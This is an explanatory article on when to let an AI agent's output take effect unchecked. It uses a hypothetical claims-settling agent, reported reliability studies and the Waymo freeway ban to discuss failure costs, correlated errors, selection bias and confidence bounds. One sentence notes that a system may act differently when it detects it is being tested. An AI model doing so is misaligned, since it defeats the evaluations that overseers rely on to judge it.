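# Adopting an AI system's output: average performance, worst-case behaviour and decision rules when the cost of failure is unknown

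## The adoption decision and the quantities it depends on

Adopting an AI system's output means letting it take effect without a person checking or redoing it. For example, a refund reaches a customer or a change to a program goes live. The main evidence for deciding whether to allow this is usually an average test score. Even when the average is excellent, the decision can be hard, because the harm from a few bad outputs can exceed the benefit from many good ones. Statistics, safety engineering and decision theory all bear on the decision, but they use some of the same terms to mean different things, so the definitions come first.

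Adoption in this sense covers only what Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call automation, where an AI agent's output is the final action. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as querying a database or issuing a payment.) *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* distinguishes automation from augmentation, where a person reviews and approves the output before it takes effect. They argue that coding assistants are widely used despite imperfect reliability because people review their output. They also argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. If staff approve everything without reading it, the review step is automation in practice and counts as adoption.

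The output is compared with a baseline, which is what happens if nobody adopts it, such as human staff doing the work or an existing system carrying on. By convention the baseline has a value of zero, and every gain or loss is a difference from it. Human staff mishandle cases too, and the zero already includes the average loss from their errors. The baseline should be the organisation's realistic alternative. If that is a well-trained team, the organisation should not measure the system against a backlog of unanswered letters.

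### The claims example

Suppose an insurer is considering an AI agent that settles customer claims. The agent reads the file, works out what the policy covers, and pays or refuses. The insurer and its figures are hypothetical, but vendors already sell agents for claims work. *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that CLARA Analytics launched what it calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims.

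Each good output gains 1 unit over the baseline, mostly in saved staff time, and each serious failure loses c units. The failure cost, c, is the loss from one serious failure divided by the gain from one good output. If a well-settled claim saves $20 and a failure costs $2,000, c is 100. The failure rate, p, is the probability that one output is a serious failure. The insurer runs the agent on 1,000 test claims and counts 8 serious failures, an observed rate of 0.8%.

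The insurer has to define serious failures before counting them. They include paying the wrong person, refusing a valid claim and sending one claimant's medical file to another. Outputs with small slips, such as a misspelled name in a letter, still count as good, so the gain of 1 is an average over outputs that range from flawless to slightly untidy.

The value of adopting one output follows directly. With probability 1 − p the insurer gains 1, and with probability p it loses c:

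value per task = (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−c) = (1 − p) − p·c

At a failure rate of 0.8%, the expected value of adopting is 0.992 − 0.008c, which is positive only while c is below 0.992 / 0.008 = 124. This is the break-even cost, the failure cost at which adopting and not adopting have equal expected value. In general, it equals (1 − p)/p. A rate of 0.8% is one failure in every 125 outputs, so there are 124 good outputs to offset each failure.

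When c is 10, adopting 1,000 outputs gains 912 units. When c is 100, it gains 192, and when c is 200, it loses 608. The agent's test score is 99.2% in all three cases.

### Three things the test leaves open

The adoption decision depends partly on p, the agent's true failure rate across all the claims it will handle. Eight failures in 1,000 test claims give only an estimate of p, which is subject to sampling error. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% would produce exactly eight failures in about 6.5% of such tests, and so would an agent with a true rate of 1.2%. The break-even cost is 199 for the better agent and about 82 for the worse one, so if c is 100, the insurer should adopt only the better agent, but this test does little to tell them apart. More testing reduces the sampling error, provided that the test claims resemble the real ones.

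Real failures differ in severity, and the formula's single c stands for their average cost. Suppose seven of the eight failures were overpayments costing 20 units each and the eighth was a disclosed medical file costing 500. The average is then 80, which is below the break-even cost. If the disclosure cost 1,000 instead, the average would be 142.5, and that one case would make adopting the system lose money. If disclosures happen once in 1,000 claims on average, a test of 1,000 claims has a 37% chance of containing none, and the insurer would then estimate the average cost of a failure at 20.

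Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, and high-severity violations were rare. They used only 26 tasks whose answer keys other researchers had verified, which makes scoring more reliable. But a request that one customer in a thousand makes is probably not among those 26 tasks, so if such a request leads to a disaster, the test will probably miss it however many times the agent repeats the tasks.

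The third unknown, c itself, differs from the other two because further testing can't settle it. The cost of a failure is how much it matters, measured against well-settled claims. This is distinct from its severity, which is a fact about the event, such as whether the agent disclosed one medical file or thirty thousand. Cost depends partly on facts outside the test, such as court awards, lost customers and regulators' reactions, and partly on values, such as whether the insurer should count the distress of a wrongly refused claimant as a loss of its own. If a head of operations puts c at 40 and a compliance officer puts it at 400, they can accept the same 0.8% failure rate from the same test report, yet the first calculates a gain of 0.67 units per claim and the second a loss of 2.2.

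A published score can contain a judgement about cost that is easy to miss. The safety score in Rabanser and colleagues is one minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, with severity weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it is limited as a guide to adoption because the worst violation can never count for more than four times the mildest. An agent that committed a high-severity violation in 8 tasks out of 1,000 would score 0.992, whether each violation cost the insurer 10 units or 10,000.

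### Four ways to summarise performance

The value per task derived above is an expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. It suits decisions that recur many times with losses the organisation can absorb, because over many claims the actual average per claim settles near it. It does not show how much the results vary. A steady small gain can have the same expected value as a large gain with an occasional ruinous loss.

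A lower confidence bound is a value computed from test data that lies below the true performance with a stated frequency, such as 95% of the time. If the insurer repeated its test on many fresh batches of claims and computed a bound each time, about 95% of the bounds would fall below the agent's true success rate. The claims agent's bound is somewhat below the observed 99.2%, and the gap depends on the size of the test. The bound accounts only for sampling error. A lower bound on the success rate is equivalent to an upper bound on p.

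A tail measure describes only the rare, most severe outcomes. The usual one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss across the worst outcomes, up to a stated share of the total. The worst 1% of the insurer's test consists of ten claims, eight failures and two good outputs. If c is 100, the average loss across those ten is 79.8 units, while the average over all 1,000 claims is a gain of 0.19. CVaR matters to the insurer if it has limited reserves or if the losses fall on people who never agreed to bear them.

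A worst case is the least favourable outcome or state within a set of possibilities, so the term has no meaning until someone specifies the set. For a single claim that results in either a good output or a failure, the worst case is a loss of c. For the expected value per claim, with p between 0.5% and 1.2% and c between 10 and 200, the worst case is a loss of about 1.4 units. If c has no upper limit, there is no worst case, because a larger loss is always possible. People who disagree about whether to "plan for the worst" often have different sets of possibilities in mind.

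### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The unknowns also differ in whether anyone can attach a probability to them. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure because the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, by calculation or from past statistics. He reserved "uncertainty", which economists now call Knightian uncertainty, for cases where the distribution is unknown, generally because the situation is so nearly unique that no group of instances exists. Knight wanted to explain why competition doesn't eliminate profits, and he concluded that only unmeasurable uncertainty could. A business can pool measurable risks, as insurers do, until they amount to a predictable expense, so he considered a measurable uncertainty "not in effect an uncertainty at all".

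Pooling also affects p and c differently in the claims example. Whether a given claim goes wrong is close to a Knightian risk, because good and bad luck largely cancel across thousands of similar claims. A mistake about c applies to every claim, so it grows with volume instead of cancelling. If the insurer believes that c is 100 when it is 200, it expects to gain 19,200 units over 100,000 claims but loses 60,800.

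Knight drew the line less sharply than later summaries suggest. He accepted that even personal judgements show some regularity when grouped, and that a person facing a single uncertain case will still express an opinion as a probability and act on it. The insurer could likewise assign probabilities to the possible values of c and take the average. Because the value per task is linear in c, only the mean of c would matter. If 40 and 400 have equal weight, the mean is 220 and adopting makes a loss. If the weights are 80% and 20%, the mean is 112 and adopting makes a gain. The answer then depends on weights for which neither the head of operations nor the compliance officer has any evidence.

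Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the policy research institute RAND, built a wider concept around this difficulty, called deep uncertainty. It exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that connects actions to results, the probabilities of the key variables, or the value of the outcomes. The last item goes beyond Knight, whose distinction concerns only probabilities. Two people, like the two managers at the insurer, can accept every probability in a problem and still face deep uncertainty because they value the results differently. Lempert and colleagues grant that expected value is the only logically consistent basis for a decision when its assumptions hold. They object to using it where the probabilities have no solid basis, because each party will then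 tend to choose the ones that favour the policy it already wanted.

Their own subject was sustainable development over the twenty-first century, but a claims office gets new data every day, so calling its failure rate deeply uncertain would be an exaggeration. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau et al., 2019) offers a finer scale, with four levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. It grades separately the outside world, the model of the system, its outcomes and the weights that people place on those outcomes, so different parts of one decision can be at different levels. The claims agent's failure rate belongs at the second level, where probabilities are available. The failure cost belongs at the third if the parties can narrow it to a few candidate values without probabilities, and at the fourth, which is deep uncertainty, if the plausible range stays wide. Marchau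 and colleagues also caution that the elaborate methods designed for deep uncertainty bring little benefit when the decision-maker has few options. The insurer has only two, adopting or not adopting, so simpler rules may serve it just as well.

The insurer first needs to check whether the overall figure of 99.2% hides a group of claims on which the agent does badly. It can then use a lower confidence bound to account for sampling error in p, and methods for estimating rare events to assess the severity of the tail. For c, it can start from the break-even cost of 124, because it may be able to agree that c is well below or well above 124 without agreeing on a figure. If the plausible range for c extends both below and above 124, the insurer needs a decision rule that doesn't use probabilities, such as maximin, which compares options by their worst outcomes. All of this assumes that the agent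 handles real claims as it handled the test claims. If it does worse in use, the estimates of p and severity are both too favourable, which is one reason an insurer might begin with only small claims or one branch office.

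## How a good average can mislead, and when it is enough

The case for judging an AI system by its average performance depends on using the system many times. If failures are independent, the option with the higher expected value almost certainly does better over enough claims.

How soon this happens depends on the failure cost. With a failure rate of 0.8% and c = 100, the result of a single claim has a standard deviation of about 9, far more than its mean of 0.192. Over 1,000 claims the expected gain is 192, but there is a 28% chance of ten or more failures, enough to cause an overall loss. The chance of a loss falls to about 2% over 10,000 claims and is negligible over 100,000. If c is only 10, the insurer would lose money over 1,000 claims only if at least 91 failed, and it expects eight failures.

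The argument holds only if each loss is small relative to the insurer's funds, because a bankrupt company can't collect later gains. Suppose each round of a bet is equally likely to increase a player's whole stake by 50% or reduce it by 40%. The average gain is 5% per round, but a player with ordinary luck has about half a percent of the original stake left after 100 rounds. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average.

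A good average is also more likely to be enough when errors are reversible. An insurer can usually recover an overpayment, which keeps c low, and it can stop the agent when overpayments start to accumulate. But once a stranger has read a medical file, the insurer can't undo the disclosure.

### Failures that copies of a model share

Independent errors are the condition that AI systems are most likely to break. Ten copies of one model will probably all misread a new policy clause the same way, on every claim where it applies, while ten claims handlers may misread it in different ways and some will read it correctly.

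Suppose the agent fails on 0.4% of claims in most months, but in one month out of twenty a change to the claim form raises the rate to 8.4%. The long-run failure rate is still 0.8%. With 10,000 claims a month and a c of 100, an ordinary month gains 5,960 units and a bad month loses 74,840. The average gain is 1,920 units a month, the same as with independent failures, but no actual month comes close to that figure. A test run in an ordinary month will put the failure rate at about 0.4%.

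More claims don't solve this. If σ is the standard deviation of one claim's result and ρ is the correlation between two claims in the same month, the average over n claims has this variance:

variance of the average = σ² × [(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second does not. Here ρ is about 0.04, so the standard deviation of a month's average result per claim does not fall below about 1.8 units however many claims arrive, while the expected gain is 0.19 units per claim. Only averaging over more months reduces it further, and it would take about seven years for the standard deviation to fall to the size of the gain.

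Shared failures also make it less effective to have one agent check another. If each fails on 0.8% of claims independently, both fail on about one claim in 15,600. But Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and they warn against multiplying the reliabilities of such agents. If the checker misses half of the first agent's failures, one claim in 250 still goes wrong.

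The average is enough when failures do little harm. At a c of 10, even the month with the 8.4% failure rate ends with a gain of 760 units. Sorting letters into folders is work of this kind, because a clerk can move a misfiled letter in a minute.

### Uneven competence

The same arithmetic applies to types of claim. Suppose 95% of claims are simple, with a failure rate of 0.4%, and 5% involve several vehicles, with a failure rate of 8.4%. The overall rate is again 0.8%. At a c of 100, a simple claim gains about 0.6 units and a multi-vehicle claim loses about 7.5. If the share of multi-vehicle claims rises from 5% to 10%, the overall failure rate becomes 1.2% and adopting loses money, even though the agent has not changed. In the insurer's test, about half of the eight failures would come from about 50 multi-vehicle claims. The insurer would see this only if it sorted the failures by type.

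*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an economics paper, treats this unevenness as an information problem in which users see a system's overall quality but not its reliability on the task in front of them. As evidence of this problem, it cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

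Gans illustrates the model with a bridge that alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres. The pylons stand for tasks the AI system has mastered, and the planks between them sag more on longer spans. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But short spans make up 20% of the bridge's length and long spans 80%, so the average span under a walker's feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. The walker's average is higher because a randomly chosen point is more likely to fall in a long interval than in a short one, which statisticians call the inspection paradox. A walker who can tolerate an average of up to 6 metres should stay off the bridge, but would think it safe if they relied on the engineer's average.

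In the formal model, tasks lie along a line and the system has the right answers at randomly scattered points, with an average of λ points per unit of length. It interpolates between these points. The correct answer follows a Brownian motion, an irregular path that can move a long way between neighbouring tasks. For a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error is d(X − d)/X. This is zero at either end, X/4 in the middle and X/6 averaged over the gap.

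The average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. The expected error that users experience is therefore 1/(3λ), not the 1/(6λ) calculated from the average gap. The value of using the system on a task is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to q, where q measures how much error the user can tolerate and is higher when the stakes are lower. A user who can't see where the system is weak should adopt it only if q is at least 1/(3λ).

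If a user whose q is 1/(4λ) calculates from the average gap, adopting appears to gain a third of a unit per task, but it actually loses a third of a unit.

Gans also uses the model to explain why surprising failures persist as systems improve. Doubling the density of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. The typical error falls, but errors remain just as uneven. A user who could see the pylons would gain by crossing only the short spans, even if the bridge weren't worth crossing without seeing them.

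The blind user in this model still maximises expected value, so the model is an argument for using the right average rather than abandoning averages. The inspection paradox creates a problem only if the test weights tasks differently from real use. If the insurer draws its 1,000 test claims at random from last year's files, multi-vehicle claims appear in their true proportion and the average is sound for a similar year. The average is not sound if a vendor assembles the test from well-documented examples. The factor of two also depends on tasks being spread evenly along the line. Real requests cluster around common subjects, on which models have plenty of training data, so the error users experience may be less than double the simple average, or even below it.

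### Inconsistency between runs

Two agents can both succeed on 90% of runs and still behave very differently. One might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth, while the other has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task. If each of the ten tasks comes up once, the expected number of successes is nine for both agents.

The difference between the two agents appears when success depends on several runs. Researchers measure this consistency as the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. With k = 8, the agent that always fails the same tasks still scores 90%, while the erratic agent scores 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43%. On a more lenient measure, the share of tasks with at least one success in eight attempts, the erratic agent scores almost 100%.

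For the insurer, this matters most when a claim takes several steps. If the agent gets each step right 99.2% of the time and a claim needs eight independent steps to go right, it settles only 93.8% of claims correctly, and the break-even cost falls from 124 to about 15.

Inconsistency can also be unfair in a way that expected value doesn't capture. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's AI agent that approves a refund request in three out of five attempts and denies the identical request in the other two. Customers with the same case then get different answers, which can damage the company's reputation and expose it to legal claims. An agent that consistently fails the same tasks is easier to manage, because the company can identify those tasks and assign them to someone else.

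### Picking the best of many variants

A system's score can also be too high because someone chose the system for its high score. Suppose a developer tries 20 variants of an agent, all with a true success rate of 90%, and tests each on its own sample of 400 tasks. Each measured score has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the highest-scoring variant will look about 2.8 points better than it is. Each measurement is unbiased, and the bias comes entirely from picking the highest. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

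When failures are rare and costly, a small bias in the measured failure rate can reverse the decision. Suppose a vendor has 20 variants, each with a true failure rate of 1.2%, and tests each on 1,000 claims. The best variant will show about six failures on average, and there is a 96% chance that at least one will show eight or fewer. The insurer's result of eight failures is therefore much weaker evidence if it comes from the best of 20 variants. If c is 100, a failure rate of six in 1,000 would give a gain of 0.39 units per claim, but the true rate gives a loss of 0.21.

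Public leaderboards also let developers choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could privately test several variants on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and publish only the best result. It identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the best variant is still sensible when the variants really differ. If their true success rates and the measurement errors both have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about half of the winner's lead is real. Testing all the variants on the same tasks also reduces the bias, because some of the measurement error is then the same for all of them. The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on tasks that weren't used to choose it. The insurer should also ask the vendor how many variants it tried.

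### Test conditions and real use

Even a random sample of past claims can differ from live work. A test file may contain a neatly typed summary, while a real claimant might type half a sentence on a phone. In live use, databases time out and people rename fields. The system may also act differently if it detects that it is being tested.

Rabanser and colleagues measured several of these effects, along with consistency, in one study. They tested 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026. The two benchmarks were the 26 verified customer-service tasks from τ-bench and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The researchers ran every task five times. Where possible, they turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's word choice, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding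 differences in the hardware.

They then changed the conditions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The researchers also inserted faults such as timeouts and server errors into a fifth of the agents' calls to outside tools, renamed data fields, and changed date and time formats. They scored robustness as the success rate under the new conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the agent's actions for rule violations.

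Consistency was low for every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they repeated it. They tended to choose similar types of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task.

Most models handled faults and changed formats well, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench, where an agent has fewer possible actions and so fewer ways to go wrong.

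A robustness score near 1 can still indicate a serious problem when failures are expensive. If hurried wording gives the claims agent a score of 0.99, its success rate drops from 99.2% to 98.2%. This one-point drop more than doubles the failure rate, from 0.8% to 1.8%, and lowers the break-even cost from 124 to 55.

The results for self-rated confidence were mixed. Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate, improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, the ability to tell the tasks it got right from those it got wrong, improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, and it fell in some of the newest models. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence ratings were no better than chance at identifying failures. An insurer's agent could thus correctly estimate its overall success rate at 99% without being able to identify which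 claims it got wrong.

Newer models also broke fewer rules. Rabanser and colleagues still left safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. If safety made up a quarter of the score, a fall in safety from 1 to 0.99 would lower the total by only 0.0025, and a slight gain in consistency would cancel it. They instead treat safety as a separate, hard constraint that any decline violates.

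Accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months of releases, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly, with a moderate improvement on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues argue that better models won't automatically be reliable, because accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect, and models are still far from that on realistic tasks. The claims agent is much closer, at 99.2%, so it has little room for inconsistency. But when c is 100, its failures on the other 0.8% of claims still cost the insurer four-fifths of what the rest bring in.

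The study has limits for a decision like the insurer's. An agent with a 99% chance of success on a task will pass all five runs 95% of the time, so the study could detect large inconsistencies but not failure rates near 1%. It covered only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and used a language model to judge safety. Turning off randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the team's online summary, also reports that the same agent's scores vary substantially between benchmarks. The insurer therefore can't rely on these figures and needs to repeat its own test claims with reworded letters and faulty connections.

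An average can also be too low if the test contains errors. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, and in some tasks correct work was marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy was significantly higher on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. An insurer that grades an agent against its own staff's past decisions could wrongly reject a good agent, because some of those decisions were mistakes.

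### Waymo's average and California's freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has a very good average safety record but still lost permission for part of its service. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5 and, in a separate incident, one tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

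The 82% figure uses the right kind of baseline for an adoption decision because it compares the cars with the people who would otherwise drive. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports it. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and counted only incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that measure, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers'.

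The advantage varied by city. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

The human baseline also affects how the cities rank. For injury crashes alone, the institute's data give Waymo a slightly larger advantage in Phoenix (about 81%) than in San Francisco (about 76%). Waymo's published figures for miles through December 2025 reverse the order, with 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco. The periods differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the baseline, which Waymo adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most and for injury crashes not reported to the police.

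We can't infer much about freeways from these results. Teoh and colleagues excluded them, and so did the human benchmark that Waymo described alongside its December 2025 data. If Waymo used the same method for the later figures, the 82% is an average for surface streets, and applying it to freeways repeats the mistake of testing a system on one mix of tasks and adopting it for another.

The figure also counts only crashes with injuries. Waymo says the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not change the average. The reduction was 82% in the data through December 2025, in Waymo's (2026) update through March, and in the data through June, although similar freeway incidents in May had already led to restrictions and a pause in service. The regulator was concerned with the hazard, and Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard"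 warning* that it cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones that continued after corrective measures.

Three cars entered the same closure, as one would expect if copies of the same software share a weakness, although poor signs could also mislead three human drivers. The average may also be out of date. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so many of the recorded miles may come from a system that no longer exists. An update can remove an old weakness or introduce a new one into every car at once.

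The ban and the 82% are therefore compatible. The average is strong evidence for the surface-street service, which California left running and which provides more than half a million rides a week across all of Waymo's cities. To judge the freeway service in the same way, the regulator would need to know how many construction closures the cars had met and handled correctly, so that it could calculate a failure rate from the three entries. It would also have to decide how much weight to give to a car driving among road workers when nobody has yet been hurt.

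## Setting a lower confidence bound on performance

The insurer's test put the agent's failure rate at 0.8%, but a worse agent could have produced the same result with a little luck. A lower confidence bound on performance accounts for that luck. If adopting the agent still beats the baseline at that bound, the good result is unlikely to be due to luck alone.

Before seeing any results, the insurer should decide what counts as one observation, how many claims to test, and which confidence level and formula to use. A tester who keeps adding claims until the bound looks favourable will sometimes get there by chance. The choice of formula can also change the decision. If c is 75, one common formula supports adopting this agent and a more accurate one does not, so a manager who chose the formula after seeing the results could choose the decision too.

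### What counts as one observation

Suppose the 1,000 results come from 250 different claims, each run four times, and two of those claims fail on every run. The insurer counts eight failures, but repeated runs measure consistency and add little evidence about claims the agent has never seen. For new claims, the evidence is two failures in 250, which gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 2.5%, compared with 1.4% for eight failures in 1,000 separate claims.

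Statisticians call such groups of related results clusters. Claims from one storm form a cluster, and so do test cases written from one template. The usual correction is the clustered standard error, which adds a term to the ordinary variance for each pair of results in the same cluster. In the 250-claim example, it doubles the standard error from 0.28 to 0.56 percentage points. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing language-model tests, cites earlier work in which the clustered errors were more than three times the ordinary ones.

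The insurer also has to decide what the test claims represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by the US standards agency NIST (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The insurer needs generalized accuracy because it will be settling new claims. NIST compares plain averages with a regression that allows for differences in difficulty between questions. On 22 language models and three benchmarks, the regression quantified the uncertainty in generalized accuracy more efficiently, though NIST notes that this depends on specifying the regression well.

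### From eight failures to an upper bound

The exact binomial method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, looks for the failure rate at which so few failures would be surprising. For a one-sided 95% bound, the insurer solves this equation for p:

probability of 8 or fewer failures in 1,000 claims, given p = 0.05

The upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.44%, which lowers the break-even cost from 124 to about 69. If c is 100, the expected value per claim is +0.19 at the observed failure rate and −0.45 at the bound. An insurer would therefore adopt the agent if it used the observed rate but decline it if it used the bound.

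Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval by default, which leaves 2.5% on each side. Here its upper end is 1.57%, which gives a break-even cost of 63. Only the upper end matters for an adoption decision, so the insurer should ask for the one-sided 95% bound.

A simpler formula adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate, giving 1.26% and a break-even cost of 78. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this approach on 80,000 simulated evaluations with known true accuracy, each containing between 3 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When a model answered every question correctly, the interval shrank to a single point, wrongly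 implying that no uncertainty remained.

Bowyer and colleagues accept the simple formula for tests with thousands of questions. When failures are rare, however, its accuracy depends mostly on the number of failures, and the insurer's 1,000 claims include only eight. If the agent's true failure rate is 1.2%, the formula gives a bound below the true rate in about 9% of tests instead of 5%.

They recommend either the Wilson interval, a better approximation that gives 1.41% here, or a Bayesian calculation. They consider the exact method too cautious in general, but it guarantees at least the stated confidence, and here it barely differs from Wilson. The Bayesian calculation starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then updates on the test results. It gives almost the same bound as the exact method and also gives the insurer a 66% probability that adopting pays at a c of 100. The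 expected value is still positive under this calculation, at +0.09 units per claim.

These formulas need each result to be a success or a failure. For scores with partial credit, such as letters that a grader marks from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that holds for any distribution of independent scores within a known range. The 95% lower bound is the observed average minus this margin, where the logarithm is natural:

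margin = range × √(ln 20 / 2n)

With n = 1,000 and a range of 1, the margin is 0.039, so an average mark of 0.90 has a lower bound of 0.86. That may be precise enough for marks, but it is far too loose for rare failures. The same margin gives an upper bound of 4.67% on the failure rate. For the value per claim at c = 100, where results range from −100 to +1, shrinking the margin to the observed gain of 0.19 would take about 414,000 test claims. The formula is loose because it uses only the range and does not account for nearly all the results being identical.

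Clustered questions remain difficult to handle in small tests. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated them, intervals based on the clustered standard error were still too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. An insurer without a statistician could keep one randomly chosen result from each cluster and use the exact method on those.

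The insurer also needs to correct the bounds if it compares several agents. With 20 agents and a separate 95% bound for each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error equally among the 20 agents, so each bound has a confidence level of 99.75%. An agent with eight failures in 1,000 then has an upper bound of 1.96%. The insurer can avoid this correction by choosing one agent and then testing only that agent on fresh claims, which also removes the selection bias.

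| Method for 8 failures in 1,000 results | Failure rate used | Break-even cost | Value per claim at c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0.80% | 124 | +0.19 |
| Normal approximation | 1.26% | 78 | −0.28 |
| Wilson | 1.41% | 70 | −0.43 |
| Exact binomial | 1.44% | 69 | −0.45 |
| Exact, one of 20 agents | 1.96% | 50 | −0.98 |
| Exact, 250 claims run four times | 2.50% | 39 | −1.52 |
| Hoeffding | 4.67% | 20 | −3.72 |

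All of this treats the baseline as known. If the baseline is an existing system whose failure rate was also estimated from a test, the insurer needs a bound on the difference between the two failure rates. Running both systems on the same claims usually gives a more precise estimate of that difference, because a claim that is hard for one system tends to be hard for the other.

### What the bound costs in missed benefits

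When c is 100, adopting is worthwhile if the true failure rate is below 1 in 101, or about 0.99%. An insurer that decides by the mean therefore adopts after nine or fewer failures in 1,000 claims, while one that requires a favourable 95% bound adopts only after four or fewer.

An agent with a true failure rate of 1.2% loses 0.21 units per claim. It passes the mean rule in about 24% of tests and the bound rule in less than 1%, so the bound rule almost eliminates the risk of adopting it. But the bound rule can also reject a good agent more often than not. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% gains 0.5 units per claim, yet it passes the bound rule in only 44% of tests, compared with 97% for the mean rule.

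A larger test reduces this conflict. If the observed rate stayed at 0.8%, the insurer would need about 7,600 test claims for the exact bound to support adoption at c = 100.

### The judgement of cost inside a confidence level

The usual defence of the rule "adopt only if the lower bound beats the baseline" is that it limits the chance of adopting a worse system to 5%, but this doesn't explain why the limit should be 5% or why the chance of refusing a better system should have no limit. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, addressed this by measuring both mistakes in terms of regret, the value lost by not making the better choice. A decision-maker can then give different weights to the regret from adopting an inferior innovation and the regret from refusing a superior one.

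Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, sets out the derivation for an estimate with a normal distribution and a known baseline. Measure everything in standard errors, and suppose the insurer adopts when the estimated gain exceeds a threshold t. If the agent is really worse than the baseline by an amount a, the insurer adopts it only when the estimate is too high by more than a + t. The probability of that is Φ(−a − t), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the agent is really better by an amount b, the insurer refuses it with probability Φ(t − b). Multiplying each probability by the value at stake, and taking the least favourable a and b, gives the largest regret of each kind:

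wrongful adoption: A(t) = maximum over a of a × Φ(−a − t)

wrongful refusal: R(t) = maximum over b of b × Φ(t − b)

If wrongful adoption counts K times as much as wrongful refusal, the insurer wants the threshold t that minimizes the larger of K × A(t) and R(t). Raising t lowers A(t) and increases R(t), so the best threshold is where K × A(t) = R(t), or K = R(t)/A(t). Tetenov also showed that no more complicated rule does better than a threshold.

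If K is 1, the two sides are equal at t = 0, so the insurer should adopt whenever the estimated gain is positive. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) similarly finds that, in a more general setting, the minimax-regret rule is less conservative than tests at the 1% or 5% level.

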